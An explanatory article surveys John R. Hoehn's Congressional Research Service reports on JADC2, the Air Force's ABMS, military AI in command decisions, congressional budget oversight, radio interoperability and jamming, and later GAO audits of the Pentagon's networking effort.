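# John R. Hoehn's reports to Congress on military AI and command networks

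## Who John Hoehn is and what he wrote for Congress

John R. Hoehn is an American defence analyst who wrote for the US Congress about how the armed forces command their units, and about the networks, aircraft and software they use to do it. He was Analyst in Military Capabilities and Programs at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that researches policy for members and committees. His main work there concerns Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a Department of Defense (DOD) plan to connect the sensors of all the military services in one network and use artificial intelligence (AI) to help commanders act on the data. DOD has also used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025, according to CRS's current *Defense Primer* on the chain of command.

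Hoehn no longer works for Congress. He is now a policy researcher at RAND and a professor of policy analysis at its School of Public Policy, according to RAND's staff biography, *John Hoehn*. He has a master's degree in public policy from George Mason University and started out at a consulting firm whose clients included the Marine Corps and the Air Force. At CRS he covered command and control, electronic warfare (jamming an enemy's radios and radars, and resisting enemy jamming), munitions and military aviation. RAND credits him with 16 publications and lists his current research areas as defence budgeting, space, and command and control. AI is not listed. RAND doesn't say when he left CRS, but his name is on two CRS reports of July 2022 and on a short primer that CRS updated on 14 November 2022, so he probably left after that.

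John Hoehn is easy to confuse with Andrew Hoehn, also of RAND, who did not write the CRS reports. Hachette Book Group's author page *Andrew Hoehn* describes him as RAND's director of research and a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy.

### How CRS writes for Congress

CRS calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" in the disclaimer at the back of Hoehn's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022). It works only for Congress, at its direction, and serves both parties, including a weapon's supporters and those trying to cancel it. Telling members what to do about a disputed programme would mean helping some of them against others, so CRS analysts do not recommend how to vote. They describe what the department wants, how its critics respond and what Congress could do, and they present unresolved issues as questions.

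The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, does make recommendations. In April 2020 it proposed four changes to the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), the Air Force's contribution to JADC2. Hoehn lists them in the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* (2022) and reports that the responsible assistant secretary of the Air Force accepted all four. General David Goldfein, a former chief of staff, did not accept them, objecting that GAO's analysis left out classified information. GAO replied that it had seen this information and that including it made no difference. Hoehn does not say who was right. He closes with four questions, including how the Air Force should balance experiments against buying mature technology.

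Hoehn's restraint is partly a matter of phrasing. He writes that DOD "argues", some analysts "question" and Congress "may consider". But he chooses which questions to raise, and his own view is sometimes fairly easy to see. In the JADC2 report, he politely criticizes the department's strategy by listing four things "potentially lacking" from it, among them what an enemy might do to the network. He admits in a footnote that his evidence was limited. DOD had classified the strategy and CRS had not read it, so he relied on senior officials' public statements. He also cites a phone call he made in April 2021 to the Joint Staff office in charge of JADC2.

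Long CRS reports follow a standard structure. In the 25-page JADC2 report, Hoehn first explains the concept and why DOD wants it. He then describes seven current efforts, from the Joint Staff's strategy to the Navy's Project Overmatch, and raises eight issues under "Potential Issues for Congress". These include missing cost estimates, radios that cannot exchange data, and the question of who should manage the whole effort. The role of AI in decisions is also one of the eight and takes up less than a page. An appendix covers the Joint Tactical Radio System, an earlier attempt at a common military radio that DOD cancelled in 2011. The two-page papers in CRS's "In Focus" series follow much the same order but leave out most of the evidence.

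Congress can act on that list of issues through its separate powers to authorise programmes and to appropriate money. Each year the armed services committees draft a National Defense Authorization Act, in which Congress establishes or continues programmes, attaches conditions to them and orders DOD to report back. Congress provides the money in an appropriations act, which different committees draft, and it may provide less than the department asked for.

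*Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022), Hoehn's two-page paper for the Congressional Research Service, describes two actions Congress took for fiscal year 2021. In the authorisation act, Congress told a council of senior officers to produce validated requirements for JADC2, meaning an officially approved statement of what the system must be able to do, by April 2021. In the appropriations act, it gave the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) $158.7 million of the $302.3 million the Department of Defense had requested, citing "unjustified growth" as one reason for the cut.

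Congress can also request information. Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine (2022), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, give examples concerning how many people are needed to operate unmanned aircraft. Members required a roadmap in one authorisation act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee requested an Army briefing in the report that accompanied another. The House committee held a hearing in March 2017 on the shortage of military pilots. These steps don't change funding, but they are how Congress ordinarily finds out what it is funding, and much of what Hoehn wrote amounts to suggestions for using them.

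### What command and control means

Nearly all of this work concerns command and control, which DOD defines as the exercise of "authority and direction by a properly designated commander over assigned forces" to accomplish a mission. Hoehn explained the idea in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), which he coordinated and CRS updated the following year. CRS began such primers for new members of Congress, according to Aftergood (2017), who recommended them in *An Introduction to Defense Policy* to anyone unwilling to read a whole book on the subject.

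The primer divides command and control into five questions: who, what, when, where and how. "Who" concerns legal authority. The Army provides infantry battalions and the Air Force creates fighter squadrons, but the combatant commands decide what those units do in a war. "How" concerns equipment. Sensors collect data, computers turn it into information, and radios and satellites carry the commander's decision to forces that may be far away.

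Congress has paid most attention to "who" and "how". Members have taken up the other three in particular cases but seldom in general. On "what", they have asked about nuclear forces and special operations. On "when", they have asked about nuclear and cyber operations, where a response has to be quick, but have let commanders decide when an aircraft should be over its target. Questions about "where" tend to become part of the larger debate about America's role in the world. This simple division is useful for reading Hoehn on AI, because software that recommends an action is part of the "how" and begins to become part of the "who".

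In the longer JADC2 report, Hoehn traces the American tradition to the German army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type orders, in which the commander states the aim and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The method suited an age when reports from the field took hours or days to arrive, so detailed orders would have been out of date before anyone could follow them.

An enemy who can break these links does not need to destroy the forces they connect. Hoehn wrote the primer with Caitlin Campbell, an analyst in Asian affairs, and Andrew Bowen, who covered Russia and Europe. It describes a Chinese concept of "systems confrontation", in which one side wins by paralysing the other's command and logistics, and a Russian doctrine of "disorganization" with a similar aim. The Congressional Research Service's updated *Defense Primer* (2022) keeps both passages almost unchanged.

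### The reports and their authors

Hoehn alone wrote the JADC2 report, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021), number R46725 in the CRS series. It was out by 18 March 2021. Further versions followed on 24 May, 8 July and 12 August, and the report had reached its tenth version by 21 January 2022, so anyone quoting it should give the date. East Carolina University librarians note in their catalogue entry for the report that CRS keeps every version since 2018 online in accordance with a public law.

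The two-page JADC2 paper, IF11493, is older. It began in 2020 as *Defense capabilities*, by Hoehn and Smagh, but Hoehn was the only author left by the sixteenth version, in January 2022. Hoehn also wrote the ABMS paper, IF11866, with research help from an intern. Its fourth version is dated 15 February 2022.

In July 2022, CRS published two reports on uncrewed aircraft ten days apart, with nearly the same title. Hoehn and Kerr (2022), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (R47067, 28 July), describe the aircraft that the services already fly or are known to be developing. They explicitly leave future concepts to the other report, and none of their five issues for Congress concerns AI. The other report (R47188, 18 July) covers autonomy. Hoehn coordinated it, but a CRS coordinator does not necessarily write the whole report.

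Hoehn and colleagues say in footnotes who wrote what. Hoehn wrote the background, the account of what uncrewed aircraft do now and most of the issues for Congress. He and Jeremiah Gertler, a former CRS aviation specialist, wrote the section on possible future missions. Michael DeVine, an intelligence analyst, wrote the appendix on drone strikes against terrorists. Kelley Sayler, CRS's analyst in advanced technology, wrote the pages on swarms, AI in air combat and lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. She also wrote the passage on what Congress might do about LAWS. It is a mistake to quote those passages as Hoehn's opinion, though the order of names on the cover makes it easy to do.

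It is harder to say who wrote R46389, *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Design for Great Power Competition*, a June 2020 report on military surveillance. Its front page and author box name only Nishawn Smagh, a National Defense Fellow, but Hoehn, in a footnote to his own JADC2 report, calls it "coordinated by John R. Hoehn". The likeliest explanation is that Hoehn took over the report after Smagh left. Fellows come to CRS for a limited term and their reports outlive it, and Smagh's name also disappeared from the two-page JADC2 paper. The June 2020 text is still Smagh's. The credit matters because Smagh (2020) was asking what part humans would have in the decision to engage once sensors and weapons were linked in real time, nine months before Hoehn's long report.

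Hoehn did not write the Congressional Research Service's general account of military AI, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, either. Daniel Hoadley, a U.S. Air Force Fellow, wrote the original, and Sayler took it over. Hers is the only name in the author box of the 2020 version. Sayler also wrote the CRS paper on international discussions of LAWS, IF11294, and Andrew Feickert coordinated the one on ground robots and AI.

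Hoehn specialized in subjects other than AI. Besides his reports on networks and aircraft, he wrote about electronic warfare and precision-guided munitions, and with colleagues about the military's use of the radio spectrum. In the JADC2 report, he says he uses "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" more or less interchangeably, and he twice refers the reader to Sayler for more on AI. He came to AI through his work on command networks, so his writing is practical, with much about data links and budgets and rather little about how the algorithms behave.

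### Who used the reports

CRS reports are government works without copyright, so anyone may reprint them. The trade news service Inside Defense circulated the October 2020 version of the two-page JADC2 paper, and USNI News, the U.S. Naval Institute's news site, also republished the text.

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, used Hoehn's work in its own research. Sharp and Hacker (2023), in *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, cite him for analysts' common complaints about JADC2, such as vague concepts and disjointed programmes. DOD had never published a full list of JADC2 programmes, so Sharp and Hacker searched its budget requests for terms such as "ABMS", "Project Overmatch" and "Mosaic", and found 23 to 25 initiatives that seemed to qualify. They took the search terms from Hoehn's March 2021 report,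 reasoning that an independent third party's list would guard against bias in their sample.

Hoehn had also borrowed from Travis Sharp. In his January 2022 revision he cited an earlier keyword count by Sharp, with the warning that it might be too low because some of the Navy's programmes were classified. This does not make the later estimate circular, because Hoehn had published his list of programmes by March 2021, before the June press report from which he took Sharp's first figure.

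## Should the Pentagon join its sensors and weapons in one network?

DOD wants JADC2 mainly because it thinks its commanders decide too slowly. They plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, according to the joint doctrine Hoehn cites, but DOD officials have argued that a future war may leave them hours, minutes or even seconds to decide.

Some of the delay comes from how the military divides command. The land, air and maritime commanders each write their own plan, based on the intent of the combatant commander above them. Hoehn notes that this planning takes many people, who have few computer tools and often coordinate by telephone. The arrangement suited the Cold War, when the main threat was large formations of tanks or aircraft. A few expensive radar planes could track them and send data to one command centre, which directed the response.

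China and Russia have watched the United States fight for 20 years and looked for ways to counter it. Their long-range missiles, air defences, jammers and cyber weapons keep US forces at a distance, which DOD calls anti-access/area denial. China has also made flying riskier for the tankers, spy planes and command aircraft that an American air campaign needs. DOD wants to respond by attacking from several domains at once (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), so that the enemy has too many threats to prepare for. But this gives American commanders more to coordinate, possibly more than people can manage unaided, which is why DOD is bringing in AI.

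Connecting more equipment should also make each piece more useful. Harrison (2021), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the gains in accuracy, range and speed grow nonlinearly as a network adds sensors, links and platforms. For example, if two services each have ten sensors and ten weapons, they can form 200 sensor-weapon pairs on separate networks and 400 on a shared one. Much of the argument about JADC2 is over whether anyone would want to use the extra pairs.

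### From radar to recommended weapon

DOD explains JADC2 by comparing it to Uber. A passenger and a driver use different apps, and Uber's algorithm matches them by factors such as distance, travel time and number of passengers. Uber then sends the driver directions over the phone network. In JADC2 the target takes the passenger's place, and the algorithm looks for the best weapon to send.

Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an American base. An Army radar detects it and sends its position to a shared data store, where software combines the radar data with readings from a fighter and a destroyer. An algorithm identifies the object as a cruise missile and predicts its path. The software then compares the weapons within reach and recommends one to the commander. The options might include the destroyer's interceptors, the fighter's missiles, a gun on the ground or an electronic jammer.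 If the commander agrees, the network sends the order and the targeting data to that weapon's crew.

DOD has tested parts of such a network. In Florida in December 2019, according to Hoehn's two-page paper for the Congressional Research Service, fighters, a destroyer, an Army Sentinel radar, mobile artillery and commercial sensors shared data in real time against a simulated cruise missile. In a later demonstration, an Army howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile. So the connections are possible, but Hoehn doesn't mention anyone trying to jam them, which makes the tests weak evidence of how the network would perform in a war with China.

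The plan depends on AI, cloud computing and communications. AI identifies the target, predicts what it will do and ranks the responses, and Hoehn considers prediction the main advance. Cloud computing lets people with different security clearances use the same pool of data, and it puts storage and processing close to the front so that the algorithms can run there. The communications network has to carry everything between them, and DOD's present one is poorly suited to this. DOD built it around operations in the Middle East, and it relies mostly on satellites, which add delay and were not designed to work through jamming.

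The Uber comparison describes the matching well but little else. Uber doesn't have to work while an enemy jams the phone network. Its drivers also choose their work and get paid for it, whereas a destroyer has a limited number of interceptors and its captain may want to keep them to defend the ship. Uber can raise the fare to persuade a reluctant driver, but the military has to rely on authority, which commanders traditionally hold within one domain. Hoehn reports that analysts ask who would make decisions across all domains.

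### The case against a single network

Hoehn gives the sceptics one paragraph near the start of his report. They question whether the technology is mature, whether DOD can afford it and whether any network could work securely under heavy jamming. He cites Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, for these doubts. Their 2021 Breaking Defense article, *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War*, goes further than his summary suggests.

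Clark and Patt think that connecting every sensor with every weapon is the wrong goal. They point out that DOD already failed at something similar, called network-centric warfare, in the 2000s. They also argue that a capable enemy will make perfect connectivity unlikely, and that only part of the US military's equipment, which spans several generations, is useful in any given situation. DOD could therefore spend a great deal on linking things that never need to exchange data. This is the strongest part of their case, and it is also a good answer to Harrison, because the number of useful pairs may not grow quickly with the size of the network, even though the number of possible pairs does.

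They also doubt that JADC2 prepares for the right kind of conflict. China has been gaining territory and influence through military and paramilitary actions short of war, and it can do so without presenting American forces with targets. Clark and Patt would rather spread out smaller forces that can combine in different ways, and use software to choose among the combinations, so that US commanders have more options than their opponents. This part of the argument is less convincing. They offer little evidence for their claim that preparing for a major war will no longer deter aggression, and a shared picture of the sea would presumably help against paramilitary boats as well as warships.

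A year later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Clark and Patt (2022) added that the US military had neither the time nor the money for "universal interoperability driven by bureaucrats in Washington". Ukrainian fighters had combined Turkish TB2 drones, Switchblade attack drones, Javelin missiles, mobile phones and Starlink terminals into working networks without waiting years for their defence ministry to set requirements. Clark and Patt admitted that it was too early to draw conclusions about the future of war. Ukraine is good evidence that soldiers can improvise networks quickly, but its soldiers were not trying to coordinate fleets and bombers across the Pacific.

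Even if every radio worked, the Pentagon would still have to decide who has authority across domains. In a later paper on CJADC2, the Hudson Institute argues that joint operations now need integrated doctrine as well as technical integration. It recommends combining systems from the bottom up, one operational problem at a time.

The strength of the sceptics' case depends on how much DOD means to connect. Sharp and Hacker describe JADC2 as a plan to link selected systems in new networks and later to link all systems in one. They call the basic aim vital but think full integration is probably as unattainable as it was in 1962. Clark and Patt have good arguments against linking everything but few against linking selected systems, which they want to do themselves.

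### What to pay for first

People who agree on the aim still disagree about where the money should go, and Hoehn sets out four views. The Joint Staff wanted to start with the data. For more than a decade DOD had tried to make systems compatible through communications standards, which cover radio frequency, waveform (roughly, the form of the signal) and encryption, among other things. The Joint Staff's strategy instead called for a common data framework, so that a position report, for example, would have the same structure whichever service sent it. Software could then use reports from any sensor. But a crew can't use well-organised data if its radio cannot receive it, and Hoehn saw gaps in the strategy that included communications hardware and the amount of data the network would have to carry.

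Todd Harrison would put the money into those connections. As Hoehn summarises his view, DOD should upgrade radios and datalinks across the force, using common electronics, such as similar chips, and radios that it can reprogram with software. Harrison (2021) also writes, in *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, that the right level of interoperability depends on its advantages and costs. He is therefore closer to Clark and Patt than he appears in Hoehn's summary, which sounds like an argument for connecting everything.

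In Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark, Patt and their colleague Timothy Walton argue for spending more on changing how commanders make decisions. They say AI could assemble a temporary network for a particular mission, find patterns in intelligence that people miss and suggest what to do. They also want better interoperability, and radio waveforms, sensors and warheads that units can adapt to new threats, but they consider DOD's centralised budgeting too rigid to deliver this variety at scale.

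Other observers would begin with the radio spectrum. They want software that detects which frequencies an enemy is jamming and moves friendly signals to others almost instantly, as a Defense Information Systems Agency programme aims to do. Hoehn's source is a press release from the Association of Old Crows, which represents people who work in electronic warfare and so can be expected to emphasise spectrum. It is probably right, though, because AI needs data sent over a working link, and in a war with China that link would need a frequency the enemy has not blocked. Common data formats are still a sensible early purchase, since they are useful on any network that survives.

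### Three ways to connect the radios

DOD owns many kinds of radios that cannot exchange data directly. Hoehn describes three ways around this problem and suggests that DOD and Congress could use more than one.

DOD can buy gateways, which receive a message in one radio format and rebroadcast it in another. The Air Force already flies one on its E-11 aircraft, and a gateway can be a subsystem of an existing aircraft, ship or vehicle, so this approach is fairly quick and potentially cheap. But a gateway may not rebroadcast in the most advanced and best-protected waveforms, which would weaken security. An aircraft that everyone relies on to translate messages is also an obvious target.

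DOD can also replace the radios. The Office of the Secretary of Defense or the Joint Staff would choose a common design and require every service to buy it. Hoehn puts Fully Networked Command, Control, and Communications (FNC3), a Pentagon research effort, in this category. New radios could give the services seamless and possibly secure communication, but they could also be expensive and late, as the cancelled joint radio programme was. An enemy may also have learned how to defeat them by the time they arrive.

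The remaining option is to write software that connects the equipment a force already has. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has a program called STITCHES that writes this software automatically, without new hardware or changes to the existing systems. The Air Force has tested it and begun taking it over. A commander could link only the units that a mission needs, as Clark and Patt recommend. Hoehn's main worry was that the software was immature, but that risk has probably shrunk since 2022 because AI has become far better at writing code. Better code alone won't resolve his other worry, that a network made quickly from systems with different classification levels might share information with people who aren't allowed to see it.

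Gateways look best for the next few years and software for the longer term. Replacing every radio is hardest to justify unless the new radios resist jamming much better than the old ones.

### Data rate, delay and jamming

Radio signals limit all of these routes. A designer wants a signal to carry a lot of data, arrive quickly and get through jamming, but Hoehn warns that prioritizing one of these may mean getting less of the others.

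Tracking a cruise missile takes little data, just its position, speed, direction and the time of the reading, but the data has to arrive fast. A subsonic cruise missile covers roughly 250 metres a second. Many of DOD's communications satellites orbit about 35,800 kilometres above the earth, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down, during which the missile moves some 60 metres. If relays and processing bring the delay to two seconds, the missile will be about half a kilometre from its reported position. Software can estimate where the missile has gone, but the estimate will be wrong if the missile turns.

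If the enemy jams the link, the radio can repeat the message or spread it over a wider band of frequencies, which makes it harder to jam. Repetition takes time, and both methods use capacity that could have carried other data. The maximum data rate of a noisy channel is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the signal power and N the noise power, including the jamming. With a signal ten times as strong as the noise, a 10-megahertz channel can carry up to about 35 megabits a second. If jamming makes the noise ten times as strong as the signal, the limit falls to about 1.4 megabits a second.

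That is still plenty for missile tracks but very little for the raw video and radar data that an algorithm at headquarters might need. One remedy is to process the data beside the sensor and send only the result, which is a good reason for DOD to want computing power near the front. But headquarters then has to trust an analysis it cannot easily check.

New technology still requires a compromise among data rate, delay and resistance to jamming. Hoehn writes that 5G, the mobile phone technology, offers high data rates and short delays, but that its performance under jamming is unclear. FNC3 appears to combine high data rates with resistance to jamming, but it relies on satellites, which add delay.

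### Who should give the orders

A network that reaches every unit would let a distant headquarters direct them all, and some officers think headquarters should do more of this. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, argues that JADC2 weakens the case for mission command, the current American form of the delegated command that Hoehn traces to Germany. McGiffin reasons that if AI and better links end the delays that made delegation necessary, the intermediate headquarters become "extraneous and cumbersome". Autonomous weapons may also replace some subordinate units and move control back up the chain of command.

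McGiffin, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, is right that slow communication was a major reason for delegating. But he assumes that DOD succeeds in joining its networks, and he says little about what happens when an enemy breaks them. He also thinks that tactical commanders will need more freedom than they usually have now, which is hard to reconcile with moving control upwards.

The US military treats mission command, in which local commanders make their own choices, as a fallback for units that have lost contact. Clark and Patt, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, argue that it should be the normal method. A distant headquarters that might lose contact has to choose its actions several steps ahead, whereas a commander on the spot can wait for better information. Many commanders acting on their own would also be harder for China to predict. These commanders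 would still need a network, but a looser one, in which software connects each of them with the forces they can still reach despite jamming, and AI adapts plans from earlier operations or simulations. Clark and Patt drew on a study they had done for DARPA, which was developing some of the tools they recommend.

The best evidence on this question that does not depend on jamming comes from RAND. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), a team that did not include Hoehn, examined whether AI would favour centralised or decentralised command. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they found that it would lead to neither extreme. Senior leaders would still set objectives and local units would still decide how to achieve them, because the main constraint on command is information, not brainpower. Forward units and headquarters each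 know things the other doesn't, and AI makes both more capable without removing that difference.

The RAND team also doubts that more sensors and faster computers will produce a clear picture of the battlefield. An enemy can use AI to coordinate decoys, send out false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. Combining data from many sensors is also NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* recommends using AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The study is conceptual and preliminary, so it doesn't settle the matter. But it counts against McGiffin's argument, because the team finds a reason to delegate even if AI is very capable.

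Large headquarters are also easy to find and hit. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes an American general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends replacing big staffs with smaller ones that use AI, partly because China plans to attack American decision networks with missiles, jamming and cyber weapons.

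China is having a similar argument. Some Chinese military researchers favour mission command to cope with large volumes of battlefield data, according to RAND (2026), but Beijing prefers centralised command because it wants political control of the army. RAND expects China to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. If so, delegation could give the United States an advantage politically difficult for China to copy.

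Delegation also has drawbacks. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, lists very high standards of readiness and proficiency among the preconditions for delegation, and not every unit meets them. Local commanders may also use up scarce long-range missiles on targets that matter mainly to them. A theatre headquarters can ration these missiles better, but it needs a network to do so. The evidence therefore favours connecting selected forces and leaving most decisions with the people closest to the fighting.

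Sharp and Hacker think DOD could realistically make only middling progress on JADC2. They say JADC2 should "first, do no harm", meaning that a half-built network should not leave US forces worse off against their enemies than they would be without it. They recommend wargames and simulations to find out how those forces would fight with JADC2 only partly finished.

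## Could Congress tell what it was paying for?

JADC2 had no line in the budget, so Congress could not look up what it cost. The Joint Staff told Hoehn in April 2021 that JADC2 would never have one. The Joint Staff also did not intend to make it a program of record, meaning a formally approved acquisition programme with its own budget and requirements. JADC2 was a concept, and the services and defence agencies would each pay for their own part of it.

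DOD's reason for this was that software changes much faster than traditional programmes deliver, so requirements written early could commit the department to buying something out of date. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complained that a traditional programme spends years refining its requirements, gathers "big, big bags of money" and delivers something years after that.

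Some members of Congress still wanted validated requirements and cost estimates first. Congress set the April 2021 deadline for requirements in the 2021 defence authorisation act, and the committees cut DOD's requests for related work, especially ABMS and 5G research. The appropriators objected to "unjustified growth" and "forward financing" in the ABMS request. Forward financing roughly means asking for money before the service can use it. Hoehn doesn't report whether DOD met the deadline. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), DOD finished the document defining the network's broad requirements in October 2024, three and a half years after the deadline.

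Congress had the stronger argument. Members could have judged the spending from something as simple as a rough cost estimate that DOD revised as the technology changed. That is much less than the long specifications Groen complained about, which nobody can change.

### Two estimates of the cost

Hoehn had no official figure to report, so he gave two from outside DOD. Travis Sharp's keyword search of the budget found about $1.2 billion for JADC2 in fiscal year 2022. Hoehn warned that this might be too low, especially for the Navy, which had put its request for Project Overmatch into three classified budget lines. Govini, a company that analyses defence spending, estimated $22.5 billion since fiscal year 2017, or about $4.5 billion a year for five years. Hoehn thought this might be too high, because Govini included other agencies, such as NASA, and technologies that DOD may not consider part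 of JADC2.

Govini's total has another problem, which Hoehn doesn't mention. DOD first set out its goals for JADC2 in 2019, so at least two of the five years in the total came before the plan existed.

DOD later put its own request at over $1.4 billion for fiscal year 2025, according to GAO. That is much closer to Sharp's estimate than to Govini's, so Sharp was probably counting roughly what DOD counts. But GAO also found that DOD had struggled to say which investments belonged to the effort. If a new radio for a destroyer counts, the total could be several times larger than if only the software does, and better accounting would not settle which to include. Hoehn expected DOD not to share the details unless Congress required it to.

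CRS had not seen the classified strategy, and part of Hoehn's text was out of date. In the January 2022 version, he still expects DOD to release the strategy by spring 2021, although he reports elsewhere that the defence secretary had approved it by June 2021. He probably kept that sentence from the first version. GAO reports that DOD signed the strategy in March 2022, so he may have been judging its priorities before it was final.

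### From a radar aircraft to a digital network

ABMS shows how hard the spending was to follow even within one service. The Air Force first meant it to replace a radar aircraft, but Hoehn's accounts differ on which one. He identifies it as the E-8 JSTARS, which tracks vehicles on the ground, in the JADC2 report, but as the E-3 AWACS, which directs air combat, in the ABMS paper he updated 25 days later for the Congressional Research Service. The E-8 is more likely, because the earliest law he lists in the history of ABMS limited the Air Force's freedom to retire that aircraft.

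In 2019 Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, shifted the focus of ABMS from aircraft and command centres to secure cloud computing and other ways of sharing data. He argued that the kind of war DOD now expected required the change. In May 2021 General David Allvin, the vice chief of staff, was still explaining what ABMS was: "Is it software? Hardware? Infrastructure? Policy? The answer is yes to all."

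That answer may well have been accurate, but it was not much use to appropriators. Congress can count aircraft and compare their price with the estimate, whereas a network that is also a policy has no obvious unit to count. The Air Force could call almost any improvement in data sharing a success.

The Air Force offered demonstrations instead, which it called "on-ramps". After the Florida test of December 2019, it held a second in September 2020, in which 70 industry teams and 65 government teams helped defeat a simulated cruise missile attack on the United States. In a third, in Hawaii later that month, a KC-46 tanker relayed data from older fighters to newer ones such as the F-22. In February 2021 the Air Force linked up with British, Dutch and Polish forces in Europe, but cut the event short to save money. It cancelled the next one, in the Pacific, for the same reason. Hoehn credits the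 Air Force with five events, but by his own description only four took place.

The first product the Air Force chose to buy was a communications pod for the KC-46. It reasoned that tankers have to fly near the fighting anyway and might as well carry the network. The purchase is sensible and fairly modest, though China is working hard to threaten tankers. But the pod falls far short of replacing a radar aircraft, and members of Congress worried that the Air Force would retire the E-3 and E-8 before it had replacements.

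In April 2020, GAO recommended that the Air Force plan how to have mature technology ready when ABMS needed it, estimate the program's cost and update Congress quarterly, regularly check whether it could afford the whole program, and put in writing who could make decisions. The Air Force's chief architect coordinated the work across several acquisition offices, and GAO was concerned that nobody had clear authority over it. Roper partly addressed this in November 2020 by putting the Rapid Capabilities Office in charge of acquisition, which Hoehn took as a possible sign that ABMS was moving from experiments to development.

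The Air Force was divided over these recommendations. General Goldfein's objection about classified information would have been weak even if GAO had never seen any, because a successful secret test doesn't show what the system will cost. Congress sided with GAO and ordered the Air Force to produce cost estimates and requirements documents. When GAO published *Battle Management* in January 2023, the Air Force was still working out the details it needed to carry out ABMS.

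### The radio that failed

Hoehn ends his report with a cautionary example, the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS). He drew the account from a report by his CRS colleague Andrew Feickert. DOD started JTRS in the mid-1990s to replace 25 to 30 families of radios, many of which could not communicate with one another. The new radios would run on software, so that one radio could do the work of several and DOD could upgrade it without rebuilding it.

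The radio for ground vehicles and helicopters was too big. Its main waveform needed so much memory and processing power that the engineers had to make the radio larger and heavier to keep the electronics from overheating. By 2005 it had a range of three kilometres instead of the required ten, and it exceeded the helicopters' limits on size, weight and peak power by as much as 80 percent. Older radios reportedly could not receive its signals. The Army considered solving this by having the radio store 19 waveforms instead of the planned four to eight, but that would have required still more memory and power. Hackers might also attack the radio's encryption, which ran in software.

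Hoehn writes that DOD spent about $15 billion over 15 years of developing JTRS, and that the programme required "an additional $13 billion at termination". The $15 billion seems to cover all of JTRS, because Hoehn's source for the costs is a 2012 news report about DOD closing the office that ran the whole programme. He also quotes from the cancellation notice that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, sent in October 2011, but that passage concerns only one part of JTRS, the Ground Mobile Radio. Hoehn doesn't explain the $13 billion. It was probably what DOD would have needed to finish the work, since ending a programme should not cost nearly as much as running it for 15 years. Adding the two figures to get a $28 billion loss would therefore be misleading.

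JTRS weakens the case for making JADC2 follow the traditional rules. It had detailed requirements, a joint programme office and a lead service for each of its five groups of radios, and it still failed. Kendall blamed immature technology, which DOD had not understood well enough at the start. But the requirements did let GAO report in 2005 that the radio had a range of three kilometres instead of the required ten, and nobody could have criticised JADC2 so precisely. DOD continued with JTRS for six more years despite this finding.

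### What GAO found in 2025

By the time GAO audited the whole effort, DOD had renamed it CJADC2, adding "Combined" to include allies, and had mostly given up its early slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful, which is close to what Clark and Patt had argued in 2021.

GAO's main finding was that DOD still had no framework to guide investment or track progress six years after starting CJADC2. DOD had produced a strategy, an implementation plan, a reference architecture and several other documents. Yet officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2, and Air Force officials said the documents had not changed how they thought about command and control. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China, was among those asking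 which projects to put first. The October 2024 requirements document helped by listing 12 functions that the connected systems should perform, such as tracking a target continuously across domains, but the list doesn't show how far DOD has got with any of them.

The auditors did find progress. DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had held 12 experiments using live data, about one every three months. In one, it joined two large data systems so that planners could immediately see whether they had the supplies for a proposed operation. Previously, they had collected the logistics information separately and combined it in documents and slides. These results are better evidence for Groen's approach than the Air Force's demonstrations, because some commands went on to use what the office had tested. However, DOD had not shared the lessons widely, so other units risked solving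 the same problems again.

Some of the remaining obstacles had little to do with technology. Officials who classify data can make it very hard to share later, even with close allies. Even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. The team in charge of CJADC2 told GAO that such problems were outside its authority, and GAO found that nobody else was working on several of them.

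GAO recommended that DOD create the missing framework, share what it learned from experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. DOD agreed with the last two recommendations and partly agreed with the first, replying that its existing process for managing groups of related programmes would eventually serve the same purpose. GAO accepted that this could largely work. GAO's web page for the report lists all three recommendations as open.

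### Maven gets its own budget line

In March 2026 DOD moved partway towards what Congress had wanted. Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. Maven is a Palantir software platform that combines data from many military systems on one display. It grew out of Project Maven, which DOD launched in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. Feinberg wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

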